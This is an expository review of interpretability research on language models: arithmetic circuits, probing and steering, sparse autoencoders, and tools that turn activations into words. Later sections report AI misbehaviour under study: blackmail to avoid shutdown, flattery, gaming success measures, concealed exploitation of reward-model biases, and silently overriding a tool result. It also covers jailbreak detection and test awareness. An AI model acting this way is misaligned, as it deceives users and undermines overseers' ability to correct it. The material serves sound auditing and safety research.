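C is a matrix fitted by regression. The line tracks the number's size, the circle with T = 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and the one with T = 10 shows its last digit.

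To test whether the model uses this structure, they replaced GPT-J's activation for the first number in a sum with the fitted helix and patched that into a run on another sum. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the effect than the leading principal components did.

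In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, and note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

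#### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts. In Llama 3 8B, they first found a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward layers with a faithfulness of 0.96. Within the middle and late feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

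Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular last digit. Each raises the correct answer's logit a little, and together they make it the most likely token.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy more on prompts that fitted the rule than on others. The average drop was only 29 points, from about 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model answered wrongly, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly weaker than when it answered correctly, although more neurons matched the prompt on average. Mistakes therefore don't appear to come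 from too few rules applying.

The researchers chose the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons' activity. They acknowledge that these types may reflect how people describe numbers as much as how the model computes.

#### Lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph has two main routes. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The two routes together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1.

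Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 left the route for approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The lookup feature also works outside explicit sums. It is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995 from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing it with the feature for two 9s changed the prediction to 1998.

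### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts differ in more than the proposed algorithm:

| | Helix | Heuristics | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Units | Directions in the residual stream | Single neurons | Transcoder features |
| Main causal test | Patching in a fitted helix | Removing the neurons that follow a rule | Suppressing groups of features |
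| How the model gets from a and b to the sum | Rotation | Many simple rules | Digit-pair table plus approximate size |

The studies agree well on where the computation happens. In all of them, attention brings information about both numbers to the last token, where feed-forward layers compute the sum. Two of the studies examined the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though both relied on patching to find the important parts.

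The claims about content also overlap more than the names suggest. A wave with a period of 10 can implement a rule about the last digit. Take

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

A cosine wave with period 10 that peaks at 5 equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, and at most 0.81 otherwise. A neuron that becomes active only when the wave exceeds 0.9 would therefore look exactly like a rule for sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of a linear trend and such waves, which together form a helix. These approximations kept roughly 75% of the performance of the real values. Some of Haiku's features have similar patterns, but others, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the waves, so the helix is an incomplete description.

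The disagreement is about which algorithm the model uses, and neither the helix nor the rules settle it. Any method of addition has to produce some representation of the sum. If a model represents numbers as helices, finding a helix for a + b late in the network is good evidence that the model represents the sum there, but little evidence that it computed the sum by rotation. Neurons that follow simple rules could also be carrying out a single algorithm together. In the Pizza networks, for example, many neurons each respond to a range of angles, and together they double an angle.

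There is also a mathematical reason to expect intermediate steps like Haiku's lookup features. If a feature's input is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature is active whenever its input is positive, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature or ReLU neuron that takes the two numbers directly as input can be active for all sums equal to 5 and no others. An intermediate step is needed, which could be a table of digit pairs, a product of waves or something else.

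Part of the difference may come from the transcoder. In their replication, Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards preserving information but not the arrangement of activations in space. A transcoder could therefore reproduce a model's answers with lookup features even if the model adds with a helix.

As Lindsey and colleagues note, a graph for 57 + 39 traces one run, like the Dallas graph, whereas researchers found the helix by comparing activations across many numbers. The Anthropic study partly made up for this by plotting each feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and examining the fixed connections between features. The same pattern, from features for single numbers through lookup features to sums, appeared beyond the original prompt. The lookup tables therefore describe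 more than 36 + 59, though this doesn't show that the transcoder preserved the geometry.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse features and geometry within one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on another numerical task, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. The tokens it receives vary in length, so the count isn't in its input.

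They found ten features that track the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When they reconstructed the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. The features and the curve therefore describe the same representation. At any count, two or three neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

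Replacing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break, so the model uses the representation. The model does not store the count along a straight line, though a simple probe could wrongly suggest that it does, because a linear regression predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985).

The curve makes the next step easier to understand. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width. On a plain circle, with θ the angle per character and φ the rotation, the match between count i and width k would be

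cos(θ(k − i) − φ)

This is largest when k − i = φ/θ, so the head responds when a certain number of characters remain, whatever the line width. The final step of Clock compares angles in the same way. In one of these heads, the best-matching directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, compared with about 0.25 in the residual stream. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Several heads with different rotations together measure the remaining space more precisely than one head could.

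Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to disrupt the model's prediction of line breaks. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which appear in records of code changes, as if a line started there. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose made the prediction worse. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and those that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

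The researchers say a feature-based explanation carries a "complexity tax" because, even if it is true, it breaks one simple operation into many small interactions. Yet they needed the features to find the geometry. They had first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Once the features had led them to separate character count from line width, they could look for the curves directly, because a character count is a known number that they could vary at will. For the parts of the computation that depend on meaning, such as choosing the next word, they had only the features.

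## Concepts that can be detected and used to change behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues could check their account of line breaks against an exact character count, but truthfulness, harmful intent and desperation have no such measure. To show that a model represents one of these concepts, researchers usually rely on an observational test, which detects the concept in activations, often with a probe, and an interventional test, which steers the model towards or away from it.

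The direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best changes it, although researchers often steer with directions taken from probes.

### Why a good probe can steer poorly

Suppose two numbers in an activation depend on a review's sentiment and on something unrelated, such as how formal it is:

h₁ = c + n

h₂ = n

Here c is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and n is the formality. If positive and negative reviews are equally formal on average, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0). A detector that uses this direction is affected by all the variation in n. A probe can do better by computing h₁ − h₂, which equals c exactly. But steering along the probe's direction, (1, −1), also lowers h₂, so part of the push makes the text less formal instead of more positive.

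Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for that variation, as the probe in the example does. As λ grows, w approaches the plain difference vector.

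Researchers studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they steered with each direction at a strength that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference vector. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference vector.

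The probe direction had only 21–64% of the difference vector's steering effect for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment. A direction between the two did better than either for sentiment, though that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts they used for the two tests.

They also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while the transferred difference vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The directions used to detect a concept may therefore correspond more closely across models than those used to steer behaviour, although errors in the maps could explain some of the loss.

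Steering results also depend on how consistently a model gives its original answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. This increased how often the models declined to answer by 18–44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had varied between samples, but by only 2–5 points where they had kept giving the same wrong answer. Random directions also had more effect where the answers had varied, though much less than the "unknown" direction did.

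A probe can also separate two concepts that a simple intervention cannot change independently. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model represented complying with a user and agreeing on the facts in distinct subspaces, but adding one vector computed from both could not change one without the other. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a direction for causal judgements matched the evidence in the prompt even when the model's yes-or-no answer did not, but the direction could not be used to switch that answer.

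A concept can also have more than one direction that steers the model. For example, researchers first tied refusal to a single direction and later to several.

### Wrong answers for users who state harmful intent

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used both tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and also traced how the concept affects the answer. Their study appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They used features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder to consider three explanations.

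One feature in Haiku normally activates on correct answers. The harmful statement weakened this activation, but in about 93% of cases the feature was still more active on the correct answer than on the incorrect one. If the feature does track correctness, this is evidence against the first explanation, that Haiku no longer represents the right answer as right.

On ordinary questions, certain attention heads in Haiku attend to the correct answer and pass its letter to later layers. When Haiku chose the wrong answer, these heads often attended more to that answer than to the correct one. If a later layer had reversed a correct choice, the heads should still have favoured the correct answer, so the problem arose earlier.

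**The evidence supported the explanation that refusal features interfere with those heads.** Goel and colleagues broke attention down into pairs of features, as in the earlier analysis of induction heads. The usual pair, "correct answer" and "need an answer to a multiple-choice question", still drew attention to the right answer, but a second pair worked against it. One feature in the second pair responds to harmful phrases. The other, which they call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary conversations where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In one head, this pair's effect on attention was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

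Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only where it entered the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same accuracy. The second result is better evidence for the proposed route because the narrower intervention leaves the feature's other effects unchanged.

The feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature. The heads therefore seem to attend less to content that looks harmful, which in these questions often includes the correct answer. To test this, Goel and colleagues strengthened the harm feature on the wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 81%. But weakening it on the correct answer did not reliably help. They suggest that several features in different layers may represent harm, so weakening one is not enough. Parts of the activations that their features did not capture also interacted with "refuse and redirect".

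Two opposing influences on attention could produce near-chance accuracy without any plan to mislead the user, whereas a model that consistently chose the wrong answer would score close to zero. Before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the model scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or used one that already existed.

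### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used difference vectors instead of dictionary features. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then computed

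v(emotion) = average over that emotion's stories − average over all emotions

Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors passed several detection tests on new text. They were most active on passages that illustrated the corresponding emotion, and they responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it, such as an eviction after 18 months of unemployment. In another test, the prompt mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain. The vectors' activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although almost all the words stayed the same. The vectors therefore probably detect more than emotional vocabulary.

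To test whether the model uses these representations, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from helping with a task to defrauding elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which rank the activities by how strongly the model preferred them. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower if they activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

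They then added one emotion vector at a time to the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the scores predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's results, because they compared different directions for one concept, while this experiment compared different concepts using only the kind of direction that had worked better for steering.

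Sofroniew and colleagues report that the model's internal representations of emotions also affect how often it flatters users, resorts to blackmail, or games the measure of success instead of doing its task. They call this pattern "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with an emotion might, partly because of its internal representations of that emotion.

The paper does not claim that the model feels anything, that the mechanism resembles the one in human brains, or that emotions are special, since the same method could probably find vectors for hunger or physical soreness. It also reports no persistent activity that holds the assistant's emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, which may be the user's or a story character's. Attention can still retrieve this information from earlier tokens, so the model could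 track someone's emotional state without storing it in one place.

### Comparing methods on 500 concepts

The two studies above each showed that one method worked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on the same 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. For steering, a language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

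| Method | Detection (AUROC, chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference vector | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Probes and difference vectors detected concepts equally well, but difference vectors steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. ReFT-r1 did better because its training rewards both detection and steering. Distributed alignment search also chooses directions by their effect on the output.

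A classifier that only counted words scored 0.91 on detection, so most of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. This makes high detection scores less informative than they seem. Prompting was the best way to steer the model, but it doesn't explain anything about the model's internals.

### Which SAE features steer

Replies to the benchmark attributed its poor steering results for SAEs to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. Few features did both. A feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it either had no useful effect or made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer raised the probability of "hair", although it did not activate mainly on that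 word, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about someone's hair.

They scored each feature by how much it promoted its expected words after a neutral prompt, and removed those with low scores. The remaining features had steering scores of 0.55 and 0.47 in two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with the 0.19 and 0.14 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But before filtering, their features already scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

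Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Both replies show that SAEs contain features that steer well. The benchmark was a harder test because it measured whether an SAE has a good feature for a concept that someone else has chosen.

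A feature's connections to later features also give a clue to what suppressing it will change. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined two transcoder features that were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both responded to "green" in similar contexts and promoted similar words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the model was asked for the hex value of green.

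They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the table shows the average position of the right one, where 0 is first, 1 is last and random ranking would give 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
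| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the test covered only ten groups, and the best result was still far from 0.

The same approach picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these features connected to later features for discussing desperation, but this one connected to features for acting on it. In a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, it normally refuses and generally recognises the setup as a test. Strengthening this feature led to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

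### SAE features as detectors

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of their features might ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features help when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are wrong, or the type of text changes between training and testing. Detectors using SAE features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

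Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes detected them almost perfectly. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of this gap. Partly because of these results, the team reduced its work on SAEs.

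Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect SAE might not pass this test. In his view, the experiment tests whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that may be false however good the SAE is. He thinks SAEs are more promising when no labelled data can separate a wanted cue from an unwanted one, because a person can read the feature labels and remove the unwanted cue.

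His objection is reasonable for detectors that use few features, but Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. These too did worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. A possible defence is that "harmful intent", as the datasets define it, isn't a concept the model uses, and that the probe combines many related concepts.

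SAEs may be more useful for suggesting what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have relied on, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler methods. The most specific features are not always the best for this purpose. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Its features identified the right turn among ten less often than ordinary SAE features (74% against 95%), but a language model judged them the better description 77% of the time.

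### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts with random weights, so researchers can check whether its features are repeatable by retraining it on the same data with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if both the direction it responds to and the direction it adds had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

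Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its matched feature in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. This figure may be higher partly because their SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs agree more. They also compared only the directions that features add, which is a looser requirement.

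Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

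As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can divide the same space along different axes. When they do, a claim that the activations carry information in that space is better supported than a claim about any one feature.

Neither repeatability nor accurate reconstruction is enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

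## Reading unspoken thoughts in frontier models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text, the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. But a model can also work something out without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it infers Texas from Dallas. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

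Researchers have built tools that turn activations directly into words. One of their main uses so far has been to check whether a model represents its situation as a possible test. A "thought" here means information in the activations that can affect what the model does, whether or not the model has experiences.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle layer is a short text instead of a list of features. Each training step works like this:

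1. Take an activation h from the model under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the same model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and h takes the place of one token's starting vector. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in total.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It outputs a vector ĥ.
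4. Measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

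An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

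### Why the descriptions can be false

At no point does the training compare a description with the truth, since nobody knows in general what an activation contains. A description only has to help the reconstructor, and it can do that in several ways without being a true account:

- The two models could develop a private code that means something different from its plain English reading.
- The verbalizer could quote the original text, from which the reconstructor could recompute the activation.
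- A false detail could accompany a true theme. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king may still lead the reconstructor to nearly the right vector.
- The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

Omissions are also possible. With an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and that part could be important.

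The evidence against a private code is fairly good. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. The NLAs do quote the text, but they were trained on activations from texts too long to fit into the description, so they could not rely entirely on quoting. The other two problems are harder to rule out.

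### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They built five tests around information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores on all five improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA is more informative. The tests show that the descriptions become more informative during training, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text, because a language model that could read the full text would also do well on them.

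The researchers measured how often the Opus 4.6 NLA makes false claims about a text by having Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from its descriptions and compare them with the original. A substantial share were false, and training did not reduce that share. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

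Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes. Their error analysis covers only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model intends can't be checked against that text, and an NLA that correctly identifies what a text is about could still be wrong about the model's motives.

Comparisons with other evidence help here. One of their cases was the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit, where attribution graphs had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning "rabbit" at the line break. In Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference Δ between the two results:

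h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had found the plan. For that model, two quite different methods lead to the same conclusion about what the plan contains and where it affects the output.

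In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect that the model had learned from faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. These examples are unusually good confirmation because they exist whether or not the NLA works.

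The third case involved a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran and outweighed the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph provides no evidence about deception.

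### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator find out what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One of the 52 biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

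Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models. Agents without access to the training data sometimes succeeded just by talking to the model and reading NLA descriptions. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that identified this as a known reward model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward model biases.

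NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented study, searching was enough and NLAs did not improve the success rate. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in any condition.

The comparison favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the NLA's creators chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Second, they initialized the NLA from the misaligned model, which had already learned about the Oxford study. Although the NLA's training text did not mention the study, a description that named it could therefore have drawn on the verbalizer's initial weights as well as the activation. Such a description is still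 useful to an auditor, since those weights came from the misaligned model, but it is weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the study when it wrote the recipe.

### Activation oracles

Researchers can ask an activation oracle a question about an activation, whereas an NLA describes the activation without a question to guide it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained activation oracles on three kinds of data: conversations with questions whose answers the researchers already knew, simple classification tasks, and a task of predicting the text around an activation.

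The oracles were tested on situations unlike their training data. In one, a model had learned to play the game Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle could identify both the game and the word from the model's activations. The model never wrote the word, so the oracle could not have copied it from the conversation. More varied training data consistently improved the results.

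In many other tests, a correct answer is less informative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Such an oracle would appear to read the model's conclusions even if it had only recovered the model's input. The paper recommends better conversation data, text that the studied model wrote itself, and activations from several layers and tokens at once.

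Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from their verbalizers and found that rewording a question moved scores by as much as 10 percentage points. The oracles also gave made-up answers that fitted the question. When one was asked about a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it answered that users had chosen "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. The researchers argue that an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, because the question itself suggests an answer. The oracles' training was minimal and used a single dataset of questions, so better oracles may have fewer of these problems. NLA training also gave the oracles no clear advantage over training a model to reproduce the text before an activation, which takes less compute.

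### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses no second language model, which removes one source of invention. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Like the logit lens, it converts a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of words. But where the logit lens treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates, the J-lens first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

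J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

U is the unembedding matrix. The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards, so it measures what an activation tends to make the model say, at that position or later, across many contexts. In the Dallas prompt, a "Texas" direction could rank high even though the next word is "Austin", because in most contexts that direction makes the model more likely to mention Texas.

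When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens also showed words like "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with the progress markers "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of activation space that a few lens directions can describe at a time. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once. The main evidence is causal. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention that left the model's automatic processing of Spanish intact but stopped it from using the fact that the language was Spanish in explicit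 reports and flexible reasoning.

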